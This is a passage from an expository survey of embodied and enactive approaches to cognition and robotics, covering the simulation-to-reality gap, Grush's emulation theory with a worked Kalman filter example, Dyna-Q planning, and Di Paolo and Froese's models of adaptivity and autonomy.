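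Clark raised a different doubt in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, his published comment on Beer's 2003 paper. He imagines a child playing the same game on a screen. She may make a move, know at once that it is wrong, and be unable to stop. People read a sign saying "Do Not Flush", understand it and flush anyway. Beer's agent has no such gap between knowledge and action, because one small network controls everything it does and the agent's movements are the only evidence of its judgements. Clark suspects that an agent which really did know circles from diamonds would turn out to have inner states that code for the difference. He admits that he may seem to be moving the goalposts, and he is, but the new demand seems fair for a theory that aims to cover human thought.

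In *Mind/body problems?*, the philosopher Manuel de Pinedo and the computer scientist Jason Noble argue that Beer was too cautious in assuming that anyone who gives up internal representations must also give up talk of knowledge and meaning. They would keep such talk and apply it to the agent and its environment together. They point out that a reader who had only Beer's equations would struggle to discover that the agent was catching circles. This is a good argument that we need descriptions at the level of the whole agent, but such descriptions can be wrong. For example, although Fitzpatrick's agents were meant to catch circles, calling them "circle catchers" would be a mistake, because they caught things 20 to 30 units wide.

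### Three levels of noise

None of this involved contact with the real world. In 1992 Brooks wrote that there was a "near certainty" that programs which worked well on simulated robots would completely fail on real ones. He warned that real sensors give fuzzy readings at best and often measure something quite different from what their users suppose. The loss of performance when a program moves from simulation to a real robot is called the reality gap.

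In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested the prediction on the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real robot behaved, then fitted the equations of their simulation to the measurements. They also recorded how much the sensor readings and wheel speeds varied at random.

They evolved neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50-centimetre square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to approach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena. For each task they ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulation, five times with the amount of noise they had observed, and five times with double that amount. They copied the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored each network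 out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched.

| Task | Noise in the simulation | Average quality in simulation | Average match with the real robot | Worst match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 4 |
| | As observed | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7 |
| | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5 |
| Seeking light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4 |
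| | As observed | 6.8 | 7.8 | 6 |
| | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2 |

Realistic noise gave the best average on every measure. The finer differences don't mean much, because the experimenters awarded the marks by eye and there were only five runs. Two of the failures are more informative than the averages because they show how the gap between simulation and reality arises.

One obstacle-avoiding controller, evolved in a simulation without noise, always turned exactly ninety degrees, which kept it circling the simulated arena and earned it a high score. It relied on a regularity that existed only in the simulation. The real robot's turns were never quite ninety degrees, so it drifted off this circuit, and it ran into things because its network ignored one side of its body.

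Too much noise in a simulation could also produce controllers that failed on the real robot. One light-seeking controller used a sensor on each side to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to have any effect. In the simulation with doubled noise, random fluctuations occasionally raised both readings together, which drove the robot forwards. This rarely happened on the real robot, which jittered on the spot or backed into the rear wall.

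Brooks's prediction was false for this robot. Jakobi and colleagues never saw a network whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour, and they described the best matches as almost identical. But they noted that the Khepera, with its accurate motors, is probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and that Brooks had likely worked with quite different machines. Even with the Khepera, Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi had done worse. They had evolved networks in a simulation built from sampled sensor readings, and the behaviour transferred badly until they continued evolution for a few generations on the real robot.

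### Minimal simulations

Jakobi argued in 1997 that most of a simulation does not have to be accurate. If it did, simulations would become slower and harder to build as robots became more complex, until they were no quicker than using the real robot. He also lowered the standard for success, so that a controller crosses the reality gap if it reliably does its task in the real world, even if the robot moves quite differently than it did in simulation.

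Jakobi uses the term "base set" for the interactions that the designer has chosen to model, which might include how an infrared sensor responds to a nearby wall and how the wheels respond to motor commands. Any working simulation also has to contain features with no basis in reality, which he calls "implementation aspects". For example, if nobody has measured what the sensors read in a corner, the program still has to return some number there, and evolved controllers may come to rely on it.

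A controller will transfer if it depends only on the base set and tolerates the inevitable errors in how the simulation models that set. Anything else it relies on may be absent from the real world. To evolve controllers that meet both conditions, the designer varies the simulation at random from one trial to the next. If the invented reading in the corner is different every time, no controller can score reliably by using it. Smaller variations in the base set eliminate controllers that need exact values.

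Jakobi tried this with two crude simulations that relied on look-up tables. One produced networks that performed a simple memory task on a real Khepera robot. The other produced networks that let a larger Sussex robot tell a triangle from a square by sight in very noisy conditions and steer towards the triangle. In both cases, the networks that scored reliably in simulation were extremely robust in reality. Roboticists later used much the same idea, called domain randomisation, to train walking robots and robot hands.

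These networks worked in the real world without having been exposed to it before, which weakens the demand for contact, at least as a condition on how an agent acquires its abilities. Dreyfus's complaint about relevance still applies, because Jakobi's method starts with someone choosing the base set. To choose well, the designer must already know which few interactions are enough for the task. That is feasible for finding a triangle but much less so for tasks that call for common sense, such as following Dreyfus's birthday story. The base set resembles a micro-world in this respect, although Jakobi tested his agents outside the simulation and Winograd's program worked only with a simulated table.

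### What a simulation can prove

Beer's agent never faced such a test, and he did not intend it to. De Pinedo and Noble call his work "an extended thought experiment". Noble, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Seth Bullock had already argued in 2000 that simulation models are opaque thought experiments.

Galileo tested the assumption that heavier things fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. The light stone should slow the heavy one down, yet the two together are heavier and should fall faster, so the assumption contradicts itself. The argument draws out what the assumption already implies without adding observations, and anyone can follow each step. A simulation also draws out the consequences of its assumptions, which its programmers wrote into it, but it is opaque because nobody can foresee those consequences or follow them unaided. Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock concluded that researchers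 have to experiment on a simulation, as they would on a natural system, until they can explain why it behaves as it does. In their view, only then can researchers ask what it implies for a theory about the world. Fitzpatrick experimented in this way by swapping shapes and kicking neurons.

On this account, a simulation can refute a claim of impossibility or necessity. If someone holds that nothing could sort objects by shape without an internal model of each shape, a single agent that sorts them without one is a counterexample, even if it is simulated. Fitzpatrick offers his result as an existence proof of this kind. It cannot show that any animal works the same way. The strength of the counterexample also depends on the assumptions behind it. Fitzpatrick worries that Beer's model contains no noise, a reasonable concern given the Khepera that relied on perfect right angles.

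The embodiment objection is a claim of impossibility, so a simulated agent could refute it by counterexample, but an agent that catches circles does so only if catching circles counts as cognition. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* argues that work in this tradition explains how cognitive agents function without settling what makes something cognitive. It rejects definitions based on behaviour and proposes one based on internal organisation, which requires roughly that an agent actively preserve a web of sensorimotor patterns that depend on one another for their stability. Beer's agent would fail this test however many circles it caught, because its weights and biases stay the same during and between trials, and nothing in it needs preserving.

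### Whether software can have a body

In 1999, Tom Quick, Kerstin Dautenhahn and colleagues proposed a definition of embodiment that deliberately leaves out what a system is made of. A system is embodied in an environment if some states of each can change the state of the other. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had called this kind of mutual influence structural coupling. Beer's agent is embodied by this definition, and so is Etzioni's softbot Rodney, whose environment is a file system.

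A boulder in a stream is also embodied in this sense, because the water wears it down and it diverts the water. Dautenhahn and her colleagues accepted that this condition is easy to meet and suggested treating embodiment as a matter of degree, depending on how rich the mutual influence is. This separates a bacterium from a boulder but gives no reason to expect a mind at any particular point on the scale. It also implies that a detailed simulation could be more embodied than a simple robot.

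In 2003 the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke responded to confusion over the word "embodiment" by listing the different things people meant by it. The broadest sense was structural coupling between an agent and its environment. Others required that a history of such coupling had shaped the agent, that it have a physical body, that its body resemble an organism's in form, or that it be a living organism. Another concerned the role of posture and expression in social life. Beer's simulated agent is structurally coupled to its environment, and it arguably meets the historical requirement too, because generations of selection in that environment shaped its network. Genghis, a robot, meets the physical requirement, but Beer's agent does not. Neither is a living organism, which many enactivists require.

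## Emulation theory and the first agents with internal models, 1990 to 2005

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. The organism could then try out several courses of action on the model, choose the best, and react to dangers before they arose. Craik used "model" to mean a physical process that runs parallel to whatever it imitates. One of his examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, whose gears and pulleys traced the height of the tide.

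Brooks's early robots worked without such a model, and Beer's circle-catching agents had little need for one, because the falling object stayed above them throughout. Some researchers agreed with Brooks that intelligence grows out of moving around in the world, but came to think that moving well requires a model. The philosopher Rick Grush stated this view most fully in *The emulation theory of representation* (2004).

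### Acting before the senses report

When someone reaches for a cup, receptors in the muscles and joints signal where the arm is. To find out how soon the brain can use these signals, experimenters disrupted them by strapping vibrators to people's tendons, and timed how long the arm took to change course. Clark (1998) reports in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind* that the delay was at least 200 to 500 milliseconds. Yet people make corrections that look like responses to feedback within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach.

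In a chemical plant, a sensor reading can arrive too late for engineers to act on it. One common solution is to add a circuit that predicts the reading. Grush calls such a circuit an emulator, and he hypothesizes that the brain contains emulators of the body and its surroundings.

In his scheme, a controller in the brain turns a goal, such as having the hand on the cup, into motor commands. The commands go to the muscles, and a copy of them, called the efference copy, goes to the emulator. The emulator combines this copy with its current estimate of the arm's state to predict the arm's next state, and the controller can use the prediction at once. When signals arrive from the real arm, the brain compares them with the signals it expected and uses the mismatch to correct the estimate for the next prediction.

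The emulator has to keep learning because limbs grow and muscles weaken, which changes the movement that a given command produces. Grush allows that it could be a large table of past commands and their results, but he assumes it has a component for each important feature of the arm, such as a group of neurons whose firing rate tracks the angle of the elbow. Calvo Garzón (2004), in *Issues of implementation matter for representation*, objects that how the emulator works matters a great deal, and that a dynamical account of it may not fit the information-processing terms in which Grush states his theory.

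### A Kalman filter with one variable

The correction requires deciding how far to trust the senses. Grush compares it to navigation at sea. The crew works out where the ship should be from its last known position, its engine speed and its rudder angle, and then takes bearings on landmarks. The crew should rely mostly on the calculation if the bearings are rough and the sea is calm, and mostly on the bearings if they are precise and the currents are strong. The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method, calculates exactly how much weight to give each.

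Suppose the emulator predicts that the hand is 10 centimetres from the edge of a table, and the variance of this prediction, meaning its expected squared error, is $P = 4$. The senses report 13 centimetres, with a variance of $R = 1$. The gain $K$ is the fraction of the mismatch that the filter applies as a correction:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

$$\text{new estimate} = 10 + 0.8 \times (13 - 10) = 12.4$$

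The new estimate is closer to the sensory measurement than to the prediction because the measurement is more reliable here. The estimate's variance is $(1-K)P = 0.8$, lower than that of either the prediction or the measurement. If the prediction and measurement variances were swapped, the gain would be 0.2 and the estimate 10.6.

If the next command should move the hand another 5 centimetres, the next prediction is 17.4 centimetres. The variance rises because muscles twitch and objects get in the way. If these disturbances add 1 at each step, it goes from 0.8 to 1.8, and the next signal from the senses lowers it again.

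With a gain of 1, the brain would rely only on the senses. With a gain of 0, the senses have no effect, and the emulator's estimates depend only on the efference copies and its own internal dynamics. Grush proposes that the brain can set the gain to 0 even when the senses are working well, while also stopping the commands from reaching the muscles. The emulator then produces mock sensations of a movement that isn't happening, and on his theory this is what imagining the movement is. In the example, the variance would climb from 1.8 to 2.8 and then 3.8 because no sensory input would reduce it, so a long imagined movement should be less accurate than a short one.

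Grush's main evidence that the brain does something like Kalman filtering comes from a 1995 experiment by Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan. People moved a hand without seeing it and then estimated where it was. They overestimated how far it had gone, and the error grew as movements lengthened from half a second to one second, then shrank for longer ones. The pattern was the same whether a force helped the hand, resisted it or was absent. Models that relied only on the senses or only on motor commands could not reproduce this rise and fall. A Kalman filter could, because its early estimates are uncorrected predictions whose errors build up until feedback arrives. This is good evidence for prediction during movement, but it doesn't show that the same circuit can run while disconnected from the body, which is the part of the theory that matters for thinking about absent things.

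### Imagined movements and rotated shapes

The timing of imagined movements is evidence for the claim about imagery. People take about as long to imagine a simple movement as to make it, and their top speed for moving a finger between two targets is the same in imagination as in reality. In brain scans, imagined movements activate the premotor areas and the cerebellum, while the primary motor cortex, which sends the final commands to the muscles, usually stays quiet.

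Grush admits that these findings support a simpler theory equally well. That theory, which he attributes to the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, holds that imagery is only the motor areas running without the body. Grush compares his own theory to a pilot in a flight simulator, and Jeannerod's to a pilot who moves her hands and feet with no simulator yet still gets instrument readings. Motor commands are different from bodily sensations, so something has to convert one into the other.

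Grush finds support in phantom limbs. Some amputees feel they can move the missing limb at will, while others feel it as paralysed. Those in the second group had often lost the use of the limb for some time before the amputation. Grush suggests that their emulators learned during that time that no command to the limb had any effect, and that nothing after the amputation corrected this. These people seem able to plan the movement but don't feel it being carried out. The example fits his theory well, but the pattern has exceptions, and his source for it is a personal communication.

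Mental rotation provides a more precise test. In the classic task, people judge whether two drawings at different angles show the same object or mirror images, and they take longer the further one object would have to turn to match the other. When Mark Wexler and colleagues had subjects solve rotation problems while twisting a handle, the subjects did much better if they twisted in the same direction as the imagined rotation. According to emulation theory, rotating the image requires a covert command to twist, which is harder to produce while the hand is twisting the other way. The command alone can't determine the image, because turning a "d" and turning a "b" presumably take the same command but produce different images.

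Wexler's result is stronger evidence than the brain scans because the effect depends on direction, which a general link between thinking and motor activity would not explain. It still doesn't show that the brain has an emulator separate from the areas it uses for seeing and moving.

### Simulation without a separate model

In 2002, Germund Hesslow, a physiologist at Lund University, proposed a simpler theory called the simulation hypothesis. It holds that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment, and it makes three assumptions. The brain can begin an action and suppress it before it reaches the muscles. It can activate its sensory areas from within, much as the eyes and ears activate them from outside. It can also learn associations by which beginning an action triggers the sensory activity that usually follows it. A suppressed action then calls up its likely result, which prompts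 another suppressed action, and so on.

Hesslow applies this to a 1949 experiment by Tolman and Gleitman. Rats explored a T-shaped maze with food in both a dark box on the left and a light box on the right. The experimenters then shocked them in a different dark box. Back in the maze the rats went right, although nobody had ever punished them for going left, so they seemed to be consulting a map and drawing an inference. Hesslow's explanation is that starting to turn left calls up the sight of the dark box, which now triggers fear, and the fear stops the turn.

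Hesslow (2012), in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*, insists that the theory needs no internal models and that simulation relies on the mechanisms normally used for moving and perceiving. Grush's objection to Jeannerod does not apply to this version, because Hesslow's third assumption supplies the step from command to sensation. That assumption also does much of what an emulator does. Hesslow comes close to granting this when he accepts that, if a model is merely a set of connections that gives the right outputs, his associations could explain how the brain builds one. He avoids the word "model" because he thinks it sounds more explanatory than it is. He and Grush still differ over whether separate circuits in the brain do the predicting, and Hesslow concedes that his third assumption has the least direct evidence.

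### Where representation begins

Clark used the emulator to answer those who wanted to do without representations altogether. In 1998 he distinguished two ways an inner state can stand in for something. In the weak sense, it carries information about the thing and helps to control behaviour. In the strong sense, it can go on guiding behaviour when the thing is absent or doesn't exist. A sunflower's inner states track the sun only while its light is present, so they stand in for it only in the weak sense. An emulator that can run without sensory input stands in for something in the strong sense.

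Clark and Grush (1999), in *Towards a cognitive robotics*, called their position Minimal Robust Representationalism. They meant it to persuade people who already accepted much of the new robotics. The emulator suits that purpose because it begins as an aid to fast movement and works with elbow angles and expected sensations, rather than describing the world in detached symbols. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on their work, quotes Grush's proposal that cognitive agents are exactly those that can switch between dealing with the real environment and a model of it.

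Grush draws the line around cognition in a very different place from the enactivists. They count a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient as cognitive, but Grush does not, because it cannot try out a tumble without tumbling. He also disagrees with them about coupling, since he holds that an agent must be able to interrupt the loop between acting and sensing to count as cognitive. One of the last Edinburgh slides offers a compromise in which cognition also requires a goal-driven, autonomous system for which things have positive or negative value. The ability to reason off-line then marks the further step to a mental life.

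### Murphy, Metatoto and Dyna

By 1990 at least one robot met Grush's condition. Murphy, which Bartlett Mel described in 1988, had an arm with three joints and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. It had to bring its hand to a target without hitting obstacles. At first it did so by trial and error, while each unit learned to predict its next input from the state of neighbouring units and the current motor command. Murphy could then disconnect its arm and camera, run the same commands on the grid alone, back out of dead ends, and then carry out a successful path in one go. Grush points out that it never used the grid to predict and see at the same time, so it had the imagery in his theory but not the filter.

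Lynn Andrea Stein at MIT extended Toto, the robot that navigated by landmarks and could return only to places it had visited. According to Clark in *Embodiment*, her Metatoto could use a floor plan to feed its ordinary controller the sonar readings it would have received along a route, and could then go straight to places it had never been. The same controller was used for steering and for imagining, as Hesslow's hypothesis proposes, although a separate program had to supply the readings. Clark doubts how far this method extends. He asks what simulated sonar, or any simulated sensing and moving, could contribute to deciding whether gun makers should be liable for knowingly producing more guns than the legal market can absorb. He argues that the more abstract the topic, the less clearly simulation applies, or the less it differs from the traditional reasoning it was meant to replace.

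In machine learning, the computer scientist Richard Sutton published the matching idea in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1990). His Dyna agents learn from real experience and from experience that a learned model generates. In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$, its estimate of the reward to come. After an action that yields reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it adjusts the estimate:

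$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The agent also records in its model that taking $a$ in $s$ led to $s'$ and $r$. Before acting again, it does the following $n$ times. It picks a state and action it has tried before, looks up the recorded result, and adjusts its estimate as if the step had just happened.

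In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Andrew Barto show the effect in a small maze where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the first success raises the estimate for the final move to 0.1 and leaves the others at zero. The preceding move gains value only when the agent makes it again, and then only $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$. An agent without a model therefore learns the route backwards, about one step per run, and needs around 25 runs to find a near-optimal path. An agent with a model needs about five runs if it takes 5 imagined steps for each real one, and about three if it takes 50.

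Dyna lets the simulated results of simulated actions reward or punish those actions, as Hesslow later suggested brains do. It also supports Brooks's point that models can go out of date. In another maze, the experimenters opened a shortcut after the agent had learned a longer route. The ordinary Dyna-Q agent never found it, because its model still had a wall there, and planning with that model kept the agent away from the place where it could have corrected the error. Sutton's remedy was a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time.

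### Catching with the senses cut off

None of this shows that an agent that copes without its senses must be simulating anything. In 2004, van Dartel, Postma and van den Herik tested this in *Categorisation through internal simulation of perception and behaviour*, using a simplified version of Beer's catching task. Each simulated robot is at the bottom of a grid 20 cells wide and 10 high. An object two or four cells wide drops one row and drifts two columns left or right at each step. The robot has four sensors side by side, each of which is on if the object is anywhere in its column, so the robot can't sense how far away the object is. It must catch small objects and avoid large ones.

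Each robot's network has one output for movement and four extra outputs, one per sensor. In the feedback conditions, the extra outputs at one step become part of the sensor input at the next, so the network can supply its own perceptions. The experimenters cut off the real input for the last few steps of each fall. They compared robots with no feedback, with feedback only during the blackout, and with feedback at all times, for every possible length of blackout. In each case they evolved 100 robots for 20,000 generations, repeated this five times and averaged the scores of the best robots.

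| Network | Memory of earlier steps without feedback | Result for most lengths of blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, in which the sensors feed the outputs directly | None | Feedback during the blackout was best, then feedback at all times, then no feedback |
| Multilayer perceptron, which adds a hidden layer | None | The same order |
| Recurrent network, whose hidden layer also receives its own previous activity | Yes | Feedback during the blackout gave no general advantage over no feedback, and feedback at all times did worse |

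The gains for the first two networks were small. With a blackout of nine steps, which covers the whole fall, every robot scored at chance.

The simulation's rules may explain why feedback helped where it did. When a robot without feedback receives no signal, the program sets every sensor to 0.5. A perceptron then gets the same input at every step, so it makes the same move each time, whatever it sensed before the blackout. Feedback lets it carry over some information from before the blackout. A recurrent network can do this without feedback, and that was enough for this task. Van Dartel and colleagues concluded that the simulation hypothesis may be too specific, and that predicting what one will perceive may depend on recurrent connections in general.

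The result also changes how to read an earlier success that Hesslow cites. Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow had trained robots to follow corridors using predicted sensor readings in place of real ones. Their recurrent networks did worse than their feedforward ones, but the researchers had not tested robots that could not simulate, so they could not tell whether the recurrent networks benefited from simulation.

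It is less clear how much this weakens Hesslow's hypothesis. Evolution selected the robots for catching and avoiding, and nothing required the extra outputs to resemble the readings the sensors would have given. Those outputs may have served only as memory, in which case the experiment compared two kinds of memory and did not test simulation. The movement output was not fed back either, whereas in Hesslow's theory the action calls up its result. The hypothesis is also about how people think, so it could be true even if simple agents can manage without simulation.

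The experiment also left out the use Craik had in mind for a model, since the blinded robots never tried out a move before making it. They kept moving, and either ended up under the object or did not. An agent that has to compare two routes before taking either needs a way to work out where each would lead, such as Murphy's grid or Dyna's table, and a memory of what it last saw is not enough.

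## Enactivists' own simulations of adaptation, habit and metabolism, 2000 to 2014

Beer's circle catcher and Brooks's Genghis both closed the loop between acting and sensing, and many researchers thought this was most of what earlier AI had lacked. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who was building simulated robots at Sussex around 2000, agreed that purposeful behaviour requires a closed loop but denied that one is enough.

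A thermostat is part of a feedback loop in which the heater warms the room, the warmer room changes the reading, and the reading switches the heater off. The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that any autonomous agent, whether a human or a thermostat, has a single overriding concern, which is what to do next. Froese and Ziemke (2009) reply in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that the thermostat has no concerns. Someone who lives in the house wants it to be warm and gets cold if the thermostat fails, but the thermostat is no worse off. The philosopher Hans Jonas had made the same point in the 1960s about a torpedo that steers towards its target, observing that a machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism must keep going to exist at all.

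Di Paolo argued that a goal belongs to a robot only if success and failure make a difference to the robot. A light-seeking robot that never reaches the light gets a low score, and the experimenter may throw it away, but missing the light does it no damage. Even with a flat battery, it is still the same robot and will work again after a recharge. Missing the light therefore counts as failure only by the experimenter's standard. Di Paolo concluded that robots care about what they are doing only in a figurative sense.

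Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, call a network precarious if each of its processes would tend to run down without the others. This is more specific than being breakable, as robots are. A cell's enzymes soon disappear if the rest of the cell stops making them, whereas a drone's rotor lasts without a working camera.

Making a robot find its own food doesn't remove the objection either. EcoBot-II, built by Chris Melhuish and colleagues, carries microbes that turn raw biomass into electricity. Froese and Ziemke imagine a version that could forage well enough to keep itself running. They deny that it would have a metabolism, because if it ran out of energy it would stop, like any other robot. But they add that its foraging and energy production would depend on each other, and that this cycle might count as autonomous even though the robot would not.

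None of this answers De Jesus's question of why self-maintenance should bring a point of view with it. Froese and Ziemke admit that a point of view doesn't follow from self-maintenance by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent it makes the whole theory. That gives anyone who doubts the theory little reason to accept the claim. In most of their simulations, enactivists don't address this step and instead explore what an agent with needs of its own would have to be like.

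### A robot with its light sensors swapped

People who wear goggles that distort their vision are clumsy at first and eventually adapt. Evolution can't have prepared them for goggles, so Di Paolo looked for an explanation in some general feature of organisms. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had proposed such a feature decades earlier. An organism has certain variables that must stay within limits, and when one goes outside them, the organism keeps changing its own organisation until it reaches one that brings the variable back. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

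Di Paolo built this idea into a simulated robot in 2000. The robot had a light sensor on each side and had to approach lights that appeared one at a time in different places. Each neuron in its network had a range of acceptable firing rates, and the neuron's incoming connections changed only when it fired outside that range. An evolutionary algorithm selected the rules for these changes, scoring robots both for approaching lights and for keeping their neurons within range.

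Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors of robots that had evolved with normal ones. At first the robots avoided the light, because turns that used to bring them towards it now took them away. This drove their neurons out of range, and the connections between the neurons changed until they were back within it. By then, some of the robots were approaching lights again. They could also recover from other disruptions they had never met during evolution.

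The robots recovered because evolution had favoured networks whose neurons tended to stay within range while the robot approached a light. Connections that brought the neurons back within range were therefore likely to produce light-seeking, even though the rule for changing connections made no reference to light.

Adaptation was only likely, though, because, as Froese and Ziemke point out, a network's connections can always settle on values that bring its neurons back within range while the robot sits in the dark. Later versions of the model make this less common but can't rule it out, because the link between the neurons' limits and the robot's success is arbitrary. Di Paolo chose the limits, and nothing would happen to the robot if its neurons stayed outside them for ever. Froese and Ziemke therefore credit the model with only a weak form of adaptivity. The model does show that a simple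 mechanism can reorganise behaviour in a situation nobody planned for, which Beer's agent couldn't do with its fixed connections.

### Choosing between two lights

Most robots have only one preference, to do their task well. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) wanted a robot that could choose between two options and keep to its choice, but still change it later. They define a preference by how committed an agent is to carrying out a choice, which an experimenter can measure by disturbing the agent. The title refers to Spinoza's doctrine that each thing strives to persevere in its being.

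Their simulated robot has separate sensors for two kinds of light, A and B, and a network of ten neurons similar to those in Beer's agents. Each of the neurons between the sensors and the motors has two acceptable ranges of firing rate, from 0.15 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. One range goes with approaching A and the other with approaching B. Outside both ranges, the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ changes according to

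$$\Delta w_{ji} = \eta_{ji}\, z_i\, p(z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the firing rates of the two neurons, and $\eta_{ji}$ is a learning rate set by evolution. The function $p$ is zero inside either range, and elsewhere its sign pushes neuron $j$'s firing rate back towards the nearer range. If neuron $j$ fires at 0.45, its incoming connections weaken until its rate falls to 0.4. If it fires at 0.55, they strengthen until its rate reaches 0.6.

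During evolution, the robots saw either a single light or one steady light and one that flickered. They scored points for approaching the single or steady light with their neurons in the matching range. Iizuka and Di Paolo then chose one successful robot and showed it 100 pairs of steady lights, so nothing marked either light as the right one. It always went to one of the two and changed its preference only four times. When they stopped its connections from changing after the 20th or 50th pair, it never switched again.

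They tested the preference by interfering while the robot was on its way to light A, which took about 750 time steps. If they swapped the two lights early on, the robot went to A in its new position. If they swapped them after about step 350, the robot was already so close to A's old position that it stayed with B, which now shone strongly on its sensors. In another test they removed A and left B in place. The robot had been selected for approaching any light that appeared alone, yet for most timings it did not go to B. Distance can't explain this, because the robot did reach A when they put it in B's place and removed B.

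The strength of the preference also varied. Iizuka and Di Paolo restarted the robot from its exact state at several points in the run, with the lights at many different angles. From its state at the 20th pair, it went to B almost wherever the lights were. At the 25th, its choice depended on their position, and by the 50th it strongly preferred A. They conclude that neither the robot's internal state nor its surroundings alone determines what it prefers, and that the surroundings can sway it more easily at some times than at others.

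These results come from one robot, and Iizuka and Di Paolo present them as a demonstration that such an account of preference is consistent. A stiff light switch also resists small disturbances and flips under a large one. Unlike the switch, the robot becomes more or less resistant through its own history of encounters, but resistance to disturbance still seems too little to make a preference. Iizuka and Di Paolo partly agree. They say that the model leaves out any appreciation of a choice's value, and that the two ranges, which they imposed arbitrarily, severely limit the robot's autonomy. Di Paolo and Iizuka, who discuss the same model alongside another, write that the purpose of a model is to help explain something and that neither of theirs comes close to being an instance of autonomy.

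### Constitutive autonomy and adaptivity

By the time Froese and Ziemke wrote, Dreyfus had called embodied AI a failure too. He thought things could matter to a machine as they matter to us only if its program included a model of a body very like ours, with motivations like ours, and he saw no chance of anyone writing one. Froese and Ziemke accept that nobody could write such a model, but they think it would be the wrong goal, because even a perfect copy of a body would not explain why having a body makes things matter. They would rather find the conditions that even the simplest organism satisfies, then look for an artificial system that also satisfies them and is simple enough to build and analyse.

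They propose constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Constitutive autonomy is their name for autonomy in the enactive sense, in which a precarious system generates its own identity. A system has adaptivity if it actively regulates its interactions with its surroundings in relation to the limits within which it can survive.

Constitutive autonomy alone provides only a crude standard, under which all events that don't destroy the system are equally good. A cell that merely produced itself could not, while it survived, treat a falling supply of sugar as worse than a steady one. An adaptive cell can detect that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and act to move away from them, so its circumstances can be better or worse for it while it is alive.

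Without constitutive autonomy, anyone could set the limits a system has to stay within. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart described a robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off, and they were willing to call it cognitive because it met this constraint. Froese and Ziemke imagine the experimenter adding a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. It would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although crossing makes no difference to the robot.

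Froese and Ziemke make the same complaint about the "value systems" that roboticists add to tell a robot how well it is doing. Domenico Parisi, for example, gave a robot two inputs meant to encode hunger and thirst. These inputs affect where the robot goes, but they consider it a metaphor at best to say that the robot heads for water because it wants to stop being thirsty. In their view, the extra inputs only complicate the path from its sensors to its motors, and the meaning comes from whoever labelled the inputs. Their objection would also apply to the homeostatic reward of Yoshida and colleagues' starving animal.

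Hunger in an animal also depends on signals that affect where it goes, and nobody would find the meaning of hunger by inspecting a nerve. The objection to value systems must therefore be that an animal's hunger concerns a body that would fall apart without food, which Parisi's robot lacks, and not simply that a value signal is only a signal. This objection depends on the requirement of constitutive autonomy, so someone who rejects that requirement can keep value systems.

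By these standards the light-seeking robots lack constitutive autonomy, and Froese and Ziemke reported in 2009 that nobody had yet produced a system that met both conditions. They call constitutive autonomy the hard problem of enactive AI. A designer who builds the agent directly has already fixed its identity, so the designer must instead set up conditions in which an agent forms itself.

They say they are not trying to replicate natural phenomena and regard models as tools for understanding difficult theories. They leave open whether a simulation of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing, a question on which enactivists disagree.

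### Evolving a pattern that sustains itself

Artificial evolution seems to be no help in explaining what makes an agent an individual, because it can't start until someone has decided what counts as one candidate. Beer chose a network attached to a round body with seven rays. Evolution determined what that agent did, but Beer had treated it as an individual from the start.

Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, accept this and look for the individual elsewhere. Autopoiesis, or self-production, is Maturana and Varela's term for the constitutive autonomy of living cells. Froese and Di Paolo suggest that researchers treat the things they evolve as components instead of agents. The interaction of these components might then give rise to a system that nobody specified.

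They tried the idea on a model they had first built to study social interaction. Two components, each 40 units wide, face each other and slide left or right along an endless line. Each has one sensor, which is on only when their centres are less than 20 units apart and does not detect the other component's direction or speed. Identical networks of three neurons control them. The algorithm rewarded pairs for making contact as far as possible from where they started. Because the components face opposite ways, one's left is the other's right, so a rule such as "always go left" would only separate them.

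After evolution, the two components find each other, settle on a direction and travel that way together, passing back and forth across each other. A component's network would settle into one steady state if its sensor stayed on, and into another if the sensor stayed off. The network reaches neither state, because each time it begins to settle, the components meet or part and the sensor changes. This repeated interruption produces the back-and-forth movement.

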